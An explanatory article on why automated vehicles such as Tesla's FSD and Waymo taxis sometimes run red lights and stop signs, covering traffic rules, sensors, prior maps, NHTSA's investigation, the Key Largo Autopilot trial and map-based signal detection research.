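# Automated vehicles that run red lights and stop signs: maps, sensing range and trucks that block the view

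## What a car must know to stop at a junction

Automated vehicles are cars in which software does some or all of the driving. They have to obey the same signs and signals as human drivers, but some have driven through red lights and past stop signs. To stop correctly at a junction, the software has to find the sign or signal early enough to brake, often with other vehicles in the way, and then work out whether it applies to the car's lane. This can be difficult even though a red light is a bright lamp in a standard colour and no other American road sign is octagonal.

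### How signs and signals set right of way

Right of way is the legal priority to enter a junction first. In the United States, it comes from state traffic law and the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), the national standard for signs and signals published by the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). FHWA's *11th Edition of the MUTCD, December 2023* (2023) lists the current version as the 11th edition with a revision dated December 2025.

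At a steady red circle, a car must stop and wait until the signal permits it to go. The manual's text, which Roundabout Tech reproduces online, requires it to stop at the stop line, before the crosswalk if there is no line, or before the junction if there is neither. After a full stop, a driver may usually turn right on a red circle, giving way to everyone else as at a stop sign, unless another sign forbids the turn. Under the manual, a driver may turn against a red arrow only where a sign allows it. To turn lawfully, software would have to read these small text signs or have them on record. The catalogue in FHWA's *Regulatory Signs, Barricades, and Gates* (2023) includes "No Turn on Red Except From Right Lane" and "Right on Red Arrow After Stop".

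A signal has several faces, each a column or row of lamps that drivers look at. Roundabout Tech's *Steady (Stop-and-Go) Operation of Traffic Control Signals* gives two rules about faces that matter for software. In normal operation, every face must show at least one light at all times, so a dark face at an ordinary signal points to a fault or a power cut. A face that controls a particular movement, such as the left turn, must also control it through the whole cycle, so the pairing of face and movement can be recorded in advance even though the colour changes. A driver may also see a red circle and a green arrow lit together. A car going straight on must then wait, while a car turning in the direction of the arrow may go, so detecting red is of little use until the software has determined which movement the car is making.

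Yellow warns that red is about to follow, and states differ on whether a driver may still enter on it. A flashing red means the same as a stop sign, and a flashing yellow lets traffic through with caution. Some junctions have only flashing beacons. For these, the manual, as reproduced by Roundabout Tech, permits only two arrangements: flashing yellow for one road (normally the major one) and flashing red for the approaches with stop signs, or flashing red for every approach. Software that recognised the colour but not the flashing could wait indefinitely for a flashing red to turn green.

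FHWA's *About Intersection Safety* describes intersections without signals as the most common type in the country. Some have stop signs, some have yield signs, and some, mostly on very quiet roads, have neither. At a two-way stop, only the minor road has stop signs. A driver on that road stops and then waits for a gap in the cross traffic, which has no duty to slow down. At an all-way stop, everyone stops. Under the usual state rule, cars then leave in the order they arrived, and if two arrive together, the one on the right goes first.

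An all-way stop looks nearly identical to a stop where cross traffic does not have to stop, at least from the driver's seat. The ALL WAY plaque that distinguishes them measures 18 by 6 inches on a single-lane road, where the standard stop sign is 30 inches across, according to FHWA's size table. A car that overlooks the plaque will wait longer than it needs to, but one that wrongly treats the junction as an all-way stop may pull out in front of traffic that is not going to stop.

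### Who is driving: Level 2 and Level 4

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers, brakes and accelerates while a human supervises and remains responsible. The best-known example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. A Level 4 system, such as the one in Waymo's driverless taxis, drives within set places and conditions without a human ready to take over. The main division is between Levels 2 and 3, because only systems at Level 3 and above perform the complete driving task, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that the levels describe features, not vehicles, because a feature such as FSD may be off or unavailable.

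The SAE role table, reprinted in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, assigns steering and speed control to the system at Level 2. The driver decides when to switch it on, supervises it, and takes over the whole task immediately whenever necessary. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that investigates vehicle defects, also holds the Level 2 driver "fully responsible at all times", including for obeying traffic laws, in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the document that opened its investigation of FSD.

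Formally, Level 2 software is never solely responsible for stopping at a red light. In practice FSD does stop for lights, and a driver who has watched it do so hundreds of times may get little warning when it fails to. The driver can correct the error only between noticing that the car is not slowing and the last point at which braking can still stop it in time, which can be a second or two, or no time at all.

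Nobody in a Level 4 car has to supervise the software. The system must handle its own failures, by bringing the car to a safe stop if necessary. The company that runs the service is responsible for the driving, though states differ on who receives the ticket. If the software misses a light at Level 4, nobody in the car is expected to catch the mistake, whereas at Level 2 the person supervising it is.

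### The task in six steps

Stopping properly at a junction breaks down into six steps.

1. Know that a control exists. The software needs some ground for expecting a signal or a stop sign at the junction ahead, whether from a map or from its own sensors.
2. See it. The sign or signal has to be in view, and large enough in the image to recognise, while the car still has room to stop.
3. Read its state. For a signal this means red, yellow, green, an arrow, flashing or dark. For a stop sign it means recognising the sign and any plaque below it.
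4. Assign it to the lane. A wide junction may present half a dozen faces at once, and only some of them govern the car's own movement.
5. Decide. Given the state, the speed and the distance left, the software must choose between braking and going on. A light that has just turned yellow makes this a real choice.
6. Stay stopped until it is lawful and safe to go. Lawful and safe can come apart: a green light does not clear the junction of a truck that is still crossing it.

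Separating the steps helps because very different faults can make a car enter on red. The car may have had no view of the signal, read the signal for the next lane, or read everything correctly and set off too soon. The complaints that led NHTSA to investigate FSD include displays that showed the wrong signal state (step 3) and cars that did not stay stopped for the whole red (step 6). A sharper camera might help with the wrong display, but not with a car that reads the light correctly and moves off anyway.

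A car without a map learns that there is a signal mainly by seeing it, so the first two steps merge. Much of the argument about maps concerns this difference.

### What each sensor can tell

Automated vehicles use up to three main kinds of sensor. Carlos Fernandez and Christoph Stiller of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology compare them in a chapter of *Roadmap on signal processing for next generation measurement systems* (Iakovidis, Ooi and colleagues, 2022).

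Radar sends out radio waves, in cars mostly between 76 and 81 gigahertz, and measures how far away an object is and how fast it is approaching or receding. It has a long range and works better in bad weather than cameras or lidar, but it measures direction about ten times less precisely than they do. Lidar sends out pulses of infrared laser light, at a wavelength of about 905 nanometres, and times their return. This produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, each with a value for how strongly the surface reflected the pulse. Cameras record visible light and supply by far the richest information of the three, including colour.

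Of a car's sensors, only the camera can tell red from green. A lidar measures the reflection of its own infrared pulse, which barely depends on which lamp is lit, and radar does not detect visible light. In 2021, Fernandez and Stiller therefore listed traffic-light recognition among the safety-critical tasks that are "only feasible with a camera, i.e. a single technology". Better software would not remove this limit, because it comes from what the sensors measure. The way around it is for the signal to transmit its state by radio, which requires equipment both at the junction and in the car.

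Designers of automated vehicles rely on redundancy, so that one sensor covers for another. If a camera misses a stationary car in the road, a radar or lidar may still detect it. Neither can back up the camera in reading the colour of a traffic light, so a driverless taxi with several lidars depends on its cameras for this just as a Tesla does. Resolving the long-running dispute over whether cars need lidar would not settle how they should read a signal.

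Lidar and radar help with the other steps. The MUTCD chapter from FHWA requires regulatory signs to be retroreflective or illuminated. A retroreflective surface sends light back towards its source, so a stop sign should show up in lidar data as a bright, flat plate with a distinctive shape. Lidar can also measure the car's position relative to nearby kerbs and poles, which lets the car use a detailed map. Radar can measure the speed of a car coming from the side, which helps determine whether it is safe to go.

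### What a map can tell

Maps for automated driving differ greatly in detail. A prior map, also called an HD map, is a detailed map that a company makes before the drive. It shows where signs, signals, stop lines and lanes are, and may show which signal applies to which lane. A navigation map is the less detailed kind that a phone or dashboard uses to plan a route. It shows roads and how they connect, and may show that a junction has a signal or stop sign, but usually not the exact position of each lamp. A car can also drive without a map, using only what its sensors detect.

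The roadmap by Iakovidis and colleagues calls the prior map a "virtual sensor". Its range is very large, and a truck cannot block it. According to the chapter, the main difficulty is keeping the map up to date with changes to the road. An outdated map can omit a new stop sign or list one that has been removed.

A stop sign's message never changes, so a correct map can hold nearly everything the car needs from it: that the sign exists, where to stop, and whether traffic on the other approaches must stop too. For a traffic signal, the map can record that it exists, where its faces hang and which lane each one governs, but even with a perfect map the car needs its camera to see what the signal is showing now.

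Even a coarse note in a navigation map that a junction has a signal is useful when the camera finds none. Without a map, the software may be unable to tell a junction that has no signal from one whose signal it has missed, and it may carry on at speed in either case. With the note, the car can treat the missing signal as a warning that something is hidden or broken, and it has a reason to slow down.

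A "vision-only" system senses the road with cameras alone, without lidar or radar. People often take the term to mean "without a map", but designers decide separately whether a car has lidar and whether it has a map, so a vision-only system can still use a navigation map or a prior map. Tesla's cars, for example, sense the road with cameras and plan routes on a stored road map.

### How often people run red lights

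Human drivers are the standard of comparison for automated vehicles, and that standard is not high. Crashes involving red-light running killed 1,119 people and injured more than 141,000 in the United States in 2024, and the deaths were up from 711 in 2014. These are the latest figures from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, as reported by Verra Mobility (2026), a company that sells traffic cameras. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives a total of 39,254 traffic deaths that year, so red-light running figured in a little under 3 percent of them. Hu's *Red light running*, written for the IIHS, reports from 2023 data that about half of the people killed were pedestrians, cyclists or occupants of vehicles that the red-light runner hit. The official FHWA series gives 1,272 deaths for 2022, but it also covers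 crashes at driveways, so comparing it with the IIHS figures would suggest a fall that may not have happened.

Red-light violations are far more common than crashes. The IIHS counts a violation whenever a vehicle enters the junction after the light has turned red, so a driver already in the junction, waiting to turn left when the signal changes, has not run the light. By that measure, someone ran a red light every 20 minutes on average at each of five busy junctions in Fairfax, Virginia, according to a study Hu cites. Hu also cites an analysis of 19 junctions in four states that found 3.2 violations an hour at each. Both studies are old (1999 and 2003) and count violations per junction, not per car, so neither gives the chance that a given driver will run a given light, which is the figure needed for a comparison with a software system.

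The comparison is also flawed because many of the people who run red lights have seen them. In a 2023 survey that Hu cites, 27 percent of drivers admitted that in the past 30 days they had driven through a light that had just turned red when they could have stopped safely. In Philadelphia, lengthening the yellow by about a second cut violations by 36 percent, and adding enforcement cameras then cut the remaining violations by 96 percent. The threat of a ticket doesn't help drivers see a light, so most of those remaining drivers could presumably have stopped but chose not to. The human totals include these deliberate violations as well as mistakes, so they probably overstate how often an attentive, sober driver fails to notice a red light.

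## Cases in which the software did not stop

Most of the public record of automated vehicles running red lights and stop signs concerns Tesla. The company files roughly 85 percent of the crash reports that carmakers must send NHTSA about Level 2 systems, nearly 4,000 so far, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Electrek, an electric-car news site that often criticizes Tesla, believes that Tesla drivers also cover more miles with such systems than other carmakers' drivers do, so the large share alone does not show that the cars are worse.

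### NHTSA's investigation of FSD

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD (PE25012) on 7 October 2025. It covers every Tesla equipped with FSD, an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. A preliminary evaluation is the first stage of a defect investigation, after which the agency can close the case, move it to a fuller engineering analysis or seek a recall.

NHTSA started with 58 reports of cars breaking traffic law while FSD was engaged: 44 complaints from owners, 11 crash reports from Tesla and 3 media reports. Fourteen of the 58 involved crashes, which injured 23 people and killed no one. A Standing General Order that NHTSA issued in 2021 requires Tesla to report a crash if a Level 2 system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash hurt or killed someone or left a vehicle needing a tow.

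Red lights account for only part of these totals. NHTSA counted 18 complaints and one media report of cars that ran a red light or misread a signal. It also found six crash reports in which a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and collided with other traffic, and four of those crashes injured people. Many of the remaining reports describe cars that moved into lanes of oncoming traffic. A single complaint could describe several violations, so adding up the categories would count some complaints more than once.

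The 18 complaints include early starts, wrong displays and cars that never fully stopped, but NHTSA does not give separate counts. AutoGuide's *3 Million Teslas Under Investigation For Dangerous Driving Using FSD* describes one complaint, from a Houston driver who reported that the car went through red lights and stopped at green ones. Failing to see the signals would not explain the stops at green lights. If the account is accurate, the car probably detected the signals but either misread their colour (step 3) or read a signal meant for another lane (step 4).

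In at least some of the six crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely and then driven on through the red light. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese news article on the case, reports that investigators inferred that the fault was in the car's decision, not its camera. NHTSA's opening document contains no such finding, and the stop alone does not establish it. A car that has stopped has probably detected the signal, unless it stopped for a queue, but it could still fail at step 3, 4 or 6 a few seconds later. An outside observer could not tell these failures apart, and the published record does not show which of them happened.

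This kind of failure is awkward for the supervising driver, who has just watched the car stop and has good reason to think the software has dealt with the light. If the car then accelerates at an ordinary 2 metres per second squared, it covers four metres in the first two seconds, enough to carry it well into the crosswalk. A central question in NHTSA's investigation is whether FSD makes unexpected moves that leave the driver no chance to supervise them.

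Several of the incidents took place at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the state's police and Transportation Authority, NHTSA judged that the problem "may be repeatable". Passing trucks or momentary misreadings should cause failures scattered over many junctions, so repeated failures at one junction are more likely to have a lasting cause there, such as the position of the signals, the way the lanes line up with them, or the car's map of the junction. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem at Joppa, but does not describe the fix or name the cause. Sina calls the fix a software change for that junction. If so, it may not have helped at other junctions with a similar layout.

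NHTSA also listed four crash reports, six complaints and a media report in which FSD went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a through lane. These cases did not necessarily involve running a red light, but software that misjudges which directions its lane allows may also follow the wrong traffic signal.

By 3 December 2025 the total had risen to 80. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, lists 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 crash reports. Most of the increase came from complaints, which had risen by 18 since October. News about an investigation tends to bring in complaints, and this one had been in the news for two months, so the rise is poor evidence that the cars had become worse. In the letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla what map data the cars were using at each place.

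The definition of the alleged defect includes signals at railway crossings. Bloomberg's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025) reports that six drivers had told NBC News of trouble with FSD at such crossings, and that four of them supplied videos. The software's task at a flashing red light at a crossing is much the same as at a red light at a junction, except that the cross traffic is a train.

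Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. A week before the deadline, the company asked for more time, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla had searched its files for words that might describe a traffic violation and still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. It told the agency that the search had returned many unrelated items, so 8,313 is not a count of violations. The memo does not include the number of records that turned out to be relevant. Once it had a list of incidents, Tesla expected to work through ten a week.

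NHTSA moved the deadline for most of the questions to 23 February. It then gave Tesla until 9 March to hand over video and vehicle data, according to Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026). These files are the most likely to identify which step failed, because they can show what the cameras recorded and what the software did next.

The investigation was still a preliminary evaluation in early September 2026, eleven months after it began, with about 80 reports and no recall, according to Sina. By then, a separate NHTSA investigation into how FSD performs in glare, fog and dust had reached the engineering stage.

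### Key Largo, 2019

The best-documented stop-sign crash involves Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler Level 2 system. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Model S on a two-lane road near Key Largo, Florida. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light, and there were large red reflectors and a yellow sign with a double-headed arrow beyond it. The car went through the junction at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

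McGee had dropped his phone and was looking for it. "I ran the stop sign and hit the guy's car," he told police, as quoted in Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025).

Autopilot at that time could keep the car in its lane, hold a set speed and slow for traffic ahead, but it did not respond to stop signs. Tesla's instructions told drivers to use it only on divided highways with controlled access, where there are no stop signs or crossing traffic, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes this gap as one of two alleged design defects that the judge sent to the jury. In terms of the six steps, Tesla had not built Autopilot to read the sign or decide what to do about it.

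The other alleged defect was that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. When a driver ignored its warnings, the system switched itself off, which Tesla calls a strikeout. The driver could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he had owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash.

McGee had set the cruise control to 45 mph and was pressing the accelerator to go faster, which complicates the case. According to the court order, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Denies Tesla Motion For Summary Judgement In Wrongful Death Suit* (2025), both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged while the driver presses the pedal by up to 20 percent, and that McGee had not pressed it further than that. They disagreed on whether pressing it had suspended Autopilot's control of speed and the car's automatic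 emergency braking. If it had, the car would have kept steering but left all the braking to McGee, who was looking at the floor. Both sides accepted that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The trial also produced evidence about the car's map. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* reproduces Electrek's summary of a forensic analysis of the car's computer, which found that the stored map data flagged the area as a "restricted Autosteer" zone. Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was nevertheless in control, and the analysis found no record of an alert telling the driver to take over. The flag concerned where Autosteer should work and did not record the stop sign, but it shows that a car can have a relevant warning in its map and still drive on if the software does not act on it.

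TTNews' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says* reports testimony on the same point from Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University. She said that before the crash Tesla was not using geofencing, which uses the car's location to block a feature on roads where it should not be used. The judge found evidence that Tesla could have used it.

The victims' side also argued that Autopilot had detected the Tahoe and failed to warn McGee (Fortune, 2025). Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the technology to stop the car "just didn't exist" in 2019 (Thadani, 2025). Both claims could be true, since detecting a parked vehicle is easier than deciding, at 62 mph, that it calls for emergency braking. Tesla's argument is weaker against the geofencing claim, because preventing Autopilot from engaging on an unsuitable road requires only a location and a map, which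 this car had.

On 1 August 2025 the jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla (Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, 2025). The jurors held Tesla 33 percent responsible, and $200 million of the award was punitive (CBT News, *Judge rejects Tesla's appeal in $243 million Autopilot fatality case*). The trial judge later refused to overturn the verdict.

Tesla then took the case to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where several outside parties filed briefs on 9 July 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) asked the court to reverse the judgment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that product liability law should not require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, presumably including geofencing (*Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive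 damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

### The rolling-stop and junction recalls

After the Key Largo crash, Tesla released software that responds to signs and lights, including FSD Beta, the test version of FSD. In early 2022 it recalled roughly 54,000 cars because FSD Beta did not always stop at stop signs. Tesla had deliberately designed the software to roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if it detected no other traffic or pedestrians nearby. This is illegal, though many human drivers do it.

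The fault in these cars was in step 5, the decision. They could find and recognise the sign and slow down for it, but then they followed a rule written by Tesla's engineers. A software update that removed the rule solved the problem.

The recall of February 2023 was broader, covering about 363,000 cars with FSD Beta. Tesla told NHTSA that the software could enter a junction with a stop sign without fully stopping, enter on a steady yellow without due caution, or drive straight on from a turn-only lane. It also sometimes responded poorly to changes in the speed limit. The turn-only fault appears again among the reports that opened PE25012 more than two years later. Either the update did not fully cure it or later versions of the software brought it back. (A larger recall in December 2023 dealt with how Autopilot checks that drivers are paying attention.)

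Drivers continued to report missed stop signs after the 2022 recall. *Tesla Driver Says FSD Ran A Stop Sign* (Nedelea, 2022) describes a driver who got a ticket that September after the car failed to stop. In another case, reported by the car website The Autopian, the driver took over from FSD Beta at 35 mph, about ten feet before a stop sign. A car at that speed covers ten feet in a fifth of a second, so the driver could not have stopped at the line. The Autopian describes the sign as completely unobscured, although some commenters suggested it was hard to see. That description rules out a blocked view, but it does not show whether the software failed to recognise the sign or recognised it and did not brake.

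### Buena Vista Township, 2025

On 6 July 2025 a 2019 Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left through the junction. The crash killed the Civic's driver, Stephen Field, 82, and injured all four people in the Tesla. The police did not mention driver assistance in their account.

Electrek's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* later linked the crash to a report that Tesla had filed under the Standing General Order. The report describes a fatal crash in the same township and month, involving the same model and year of car. It gives the time as 22:54 UTC, or 6:54 p.m. locally, three minutes before the time police gave. Electrek found no other fatal Tesla crash there that month, so the match looks sound. The report marks driver assistance as "Verified Engaged", which means Tesla had confirmed from the car's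 own data that the system was on. Tesla blacked out the narrative, the software version, and the field that would show whether the system was meant to work on that road.

The report therefore does not show whether the car was running Autopilot or FSD. Electrek thinks FSD is more likely because responding to stop signs is an FSD function. This reasoning is weak, since the car did not stop, as one would expect from a system that ignores stop signs, and Electrek itself has documented drivers using basic Autopilot on roads with junctions that the system cannot handle. If the car was running Autopilot, the software never attempted to respond to the stop sign, as in the Key Largo case. If it was running FSD, the failure could have occurred at almost any step.

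Tesla gave the car's speed before the crash as 4 mph, a figure that was not redacted. That speed would fit a car that had slowed for the sign and then rolled on, in which case the software had probably detected the sign. But as Electrek acknowledges, 4 mph is hard to reconcile with a fatal impact that set off the Tesla's airbags, so the figure may come from another moment in the crash sequence.

The driver may also have pressed the accelerator, as McGee did. Electrek suggests, as speculation, that drivers who find FSD slow at stop signs may keep a foot over the accelerator to speed the car up, then press the pedal by mistake when they need the brake. The car's event data recorder, which stores speed and pedal use around a crash, could probably show whether the driver pressed the accelerator. Tesla told NHTSA that it holds the recorder's data.

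The Buena Vista crash is one of nine fatal crashes that Electrek had matched to Tesla's redacted reports by mid-October 2026. Two others happened at junctions, in Batavia, Illinois, and Moraine, Ohio, but neither account mentions a red light or a stop sign. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches.

### Driverless taxis

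Driverless taxis have also gone through red lights, sometimes for reasons that would not arise in a privately owned car. Waymo uses remote staff to advise its cars in ambiguous situations. In January 2024 a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo taxi to proceed, and the taxi followed the advice and entered a junction on red. A moped rider coming through the junction lost control and fell, but the taxi did not hit the rider.

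Electrek notes that Waymo has also recalled its software after its taxis passed stopped school buses. An American school bus swings out a small stop sign when children are getting on or off. No map can show where that sign will be, so even a company that maps its streets in detail needs sensors to detect it.

Public reports on driverless vehicles usually contain more explanation than those on Level 2 cars. Waymo and most other operators publish the narratives in their crash reports. Tesla withheld its own until 2026, when it released all 17 for its robotaxis. Electrek read them and concluded that the software was not at fault in most of the crashes. Tesla has not released the narratives for the far more numerous crashes of its customers' cars.

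### What complaint and crash reports leave out

None of these sources gives a rate. By early 2026 Tesla's customers had driven more than 8 billion miles with FSD, by the company's count, and NHTSA had 80 reports of violations. That is about one report per 100 million miles, but the figure mostly reflects how rarely people write to NHTSA. A driver who brakes in time, or whose car runs a red light at an empty junction, may never report it. Total mileage is also a poor base for a rate because, as critics cited by Sina point out, much assisted driving takes place on highways, which have few traffic lights.

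Tesla has not published how many red lights and stop signs cars encountered with FSD engaged, or how many they would have run without the driver's help. Both numbers are needed to calculate a useful rate. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and complained that Tesla's claims that FSD is much safer than human driving were based on weak analysis. The figures for human drivers are similarly incomplete, so nobody can yet say from public data whether FSD runs red lights more or less often than people do.

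Published causes are scarce too. Tesla has redacted the narrative in 99.9 percent of its Level 2 reports, according to Electrek, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. The redacted reports usually still give the place, month, vehicle, speed and engagement status. The engagement status is weak evidence of the cause, because the order requires a report even if the driver had taken over several seconds before the impact.

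The Key Largo crash shows how much more a car's own data can reveal, and how hard that data can be to obtain. The jury heard about the map flag and the missing alert only because the victims' lawyers had the car's computer examined, and few crashes lead to a lawsuit that goes that far. According to Techdirt, Tesla acknowledged having the crash data only after forensic evidence showed that the car had sent it to the company's servers. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) draws on the trial transcripts to accuse Tesla of deliberate concealment.

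Even when NHTSA has detailed crash records, it may not count the cases in which a car ran a red light or stop sign. In an earlier investigation of Autopilot, the agency divided 956 Tesla crashes into eight categories, none of which covers running a light or sign. The largest, with 211 crashes, was for cars that hit a vehicle or obstacle in front of them. Others covered skids, accidental steering overrides and crashes that were another driver's fault, and the agency classed 131 as indeterminate. NHTSA would presumably count a crash like the one at Key Largo as a frontal collision, so the totals would not show that the car missed a stop sign.

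The record contains very little on how often a truck or other obstruction hid the signal. None of the cases described here involves a confirmed blocked view, and in several there is evidence against one. The stop sign in The Autopian's case was in plain sight, the failures at Joppa kept recurring in one place, and some cars had already stopped at the light they then ran. But blocked views could easily be missing from the reports. A driver following a tall truck may not see the light either, and so may never learn that the car ran it. If there is a crash, the obstruction would most likely be described in the narrative, which Tesla redacts.

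## Knowing in advance where signs and signals are

A map of the signals covers the first of the six steps, knowing that a control exists. It also makes the second step easier, because the software can search a small part of the image instead of the whole frame. Both benefits require an accurate map and a precise estimate of the car's position.

### From the map to the camera image

The signals' positions have to be recorded first. A survey car drives the route, and map-makers mark each signal's position in three dimensions, either by finding it in the lidar data or by triangulating it from several camera images taken along the approach.

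*The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a public dataset that comes with a prior map. The map stores signs, signals and poles as three-dimensional shapes, accurate enough to land on the right pixels when software draws them over the camera image. It sorts the signs into 220 classes from the German traffic code and links every sign and signal to the lanes it governs.

On the road, the car has to work out its own position and heading. Ordinary satellite positioning can be off by several metres, so Level 4 cars usually refine it by matching their lidar data against the stored map. The software can then calculate where in the image the signal should appear. In *aUToLights* (2023), Wu, Amenta and colleagues write this calculation with matrices, but for the horizontal position it comes down to one line:

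*u* = *f* × *X* / *Z* + *c*

Here *u* is the column of pixels where the signal should appear, *X* is the signal's distance to the side of the camera's axis, *Z* is its distance ahead, *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, and *c* is the column at the centre of the image. The row follows from the signal's height in the same way. A camera whose image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 70 degrees has a focal length of about 1,372 pixels. With that camera, a signal 100 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right should appear 41 pixels right of centre.

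The software searches a region of interest around the signal's predicted position and reads the signal's state. The region has to be larger than the signal because the prediction is never exact.

If the car's estimate of its position is half a metre off to one side, the predicted position of a signal 100 metres away moves by 1,372 × 0.5 / 100, or about 7 pixels. An error of half a degree in heading moves it by 1,372 × tan 0.5°, or about 12 pixels, whatever the distance. A lamp 30 centimetres across is only about 4 pixels wide at 100 metres, so either error makes the prediction miss the lamp completely. An error along the road matters much less. If the signal hangs 4 metres above the camera, a position estimate half a metre too far forward moves the prediction by about a quarter of a pixel.

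An error of half a metre in the car's sideways position shifts the signal's predicted position by half a metre at any range, but a heading error of half a degree shifts it by 0.9 metres at a range of 100 metres and 0.2 metres at 25. The prediction is therefore least accurate far from the signal, where an early reading would be most useful.

### The first map-based systems

The 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars on a closed course, had no traffic lights. Stanford University's entry, a Volkswagen called Junior, was among the six that finished. In *Towards Fully Autonomous Driving* (2011), Levinson, Askeland and colleagues describe what they later added to Junior so that it could drive in real traffic, including a way to read traffic lights with a camera and a map.

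Junior's software started with a list of signal positions. It began looking for a signal at a distance that depended on the camera's resolution and the car's braking distance. It then projected a region of interest onto the image, compared the contents with a template of a signal, and combined the result with those from earlier frames to estimate the signal's most likely position, where it read the colour. If a junction had several signals for the same movement, the software treated each as separate evidence, so the car could still determine the colour if one lamp was hidden. Junior used lidar to find its position, with a typical sideways error below 10 centimetres.

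A group at Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, published a similar method in the same year. Fairfield and Urmson (2011), in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, automated the map-making and mapped more than 4,000 lights. Their software estimated a light's distance from its size in the image, assuming that every light had three lamps and the same dimensions, and then triangulated its position over many frames. On the road, the software searched a region three times the size of the light. If it could not classify what was there, it assumed the light was yellow.

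In 2011 the most advanced automated cars also relied on hand-made maps for the location of every sign, including stop signs, according to Levinson and colleagues. To reduce the mapping work, they built a detector that found signs in lidar data and could recognise a stop sign by its shape, even from the side or the back. A car that recognises the backs of stop signs facing other drivers can tell an all-way stop from a two-way stop without reading the small ALL WAY plaque. About one in nine of the detector's detections was not a sign (89 percent precision), so a person still had to check the map.

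### What later tests found

Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues (2019), in *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars*, replaced the older image processing with a neural network. They tested the system on recordings from an avenue in Vitória, Brazil, with four places where three lanes go straight on and two turn left. The camera can usually see the signals for both directions, but the map held only those that mattered for the planned route. Once the car was within 100 metres, the software projected the position of each mapped signal into the image, with a circle around it that allowed for 1.5 metres of error. It ignored detections outside the circles and used the state of the detection closest to a projected position.

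That tolerance is just wide enough for the errors in the earlier example, where half a metre sideways and half a degree of heading add up to about 1.4 metres at 100 metres. The Brazilian car's sideways error was typically smaller, at 0.14 metres.

On its own, the network found 62 percent of the lights in images from Vitória, and 39 percent of its detections were wrong. Its designers still set it to accept low-confidence detections, because the map would filter out most of the false ones. With this setting, the full system first read the signal correctly at 93 metres on average, against 84 metres with a stricter one. The map therefore lets the software act on weak evidence if it appears where the map shows a light. Even with the map, the system made a dangerous error at one junction, where it briefly read a distant red light as green.

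In aUToLights, Wu and colleagues, a University of Toronto team in a student competition, used a network to search the whole image first, and their software then matched its detections to the signals in the map. Their earlier system had started from the map, and they worried that roadworks and other changes would make the map wrong.

If a detected signal matches nothing in the map, the software treats it as new once it has appeared in two consecutive frames. It estimates the distance from the signal's known physical size, which works at short range but is less accurate further out. With the 1,372-pixel camera, a signal one metre tall covers about 14 pixels at 100 metres, and a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by about 7 metres. The software then adds the signal's estimated position to the car's map.

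If a signal in the map has no matching detection, the software does not track it. This is right if a road crew has removed the signal, but the software cannot distinguish a removed signal from one that a truck has hidden since it came into range. A signal that disappears after tracking has started is less of a problem, because the software keeps it for another 15 frames.

The Toronto team also measured what each part of the system contributed, using about 10,000 images from two test sites. Adding the map cut the average error in a signal's position from 1.19 to 0.39 metres, which helped to establish which signal the camera was looking at. The map did not help the system identify a signal's type and state, including its colour, and accuracy there stayed at 92.8 percent. It rose to 96.0 percent only when the team added tracking over time, which uses the fixed order in which signals change.

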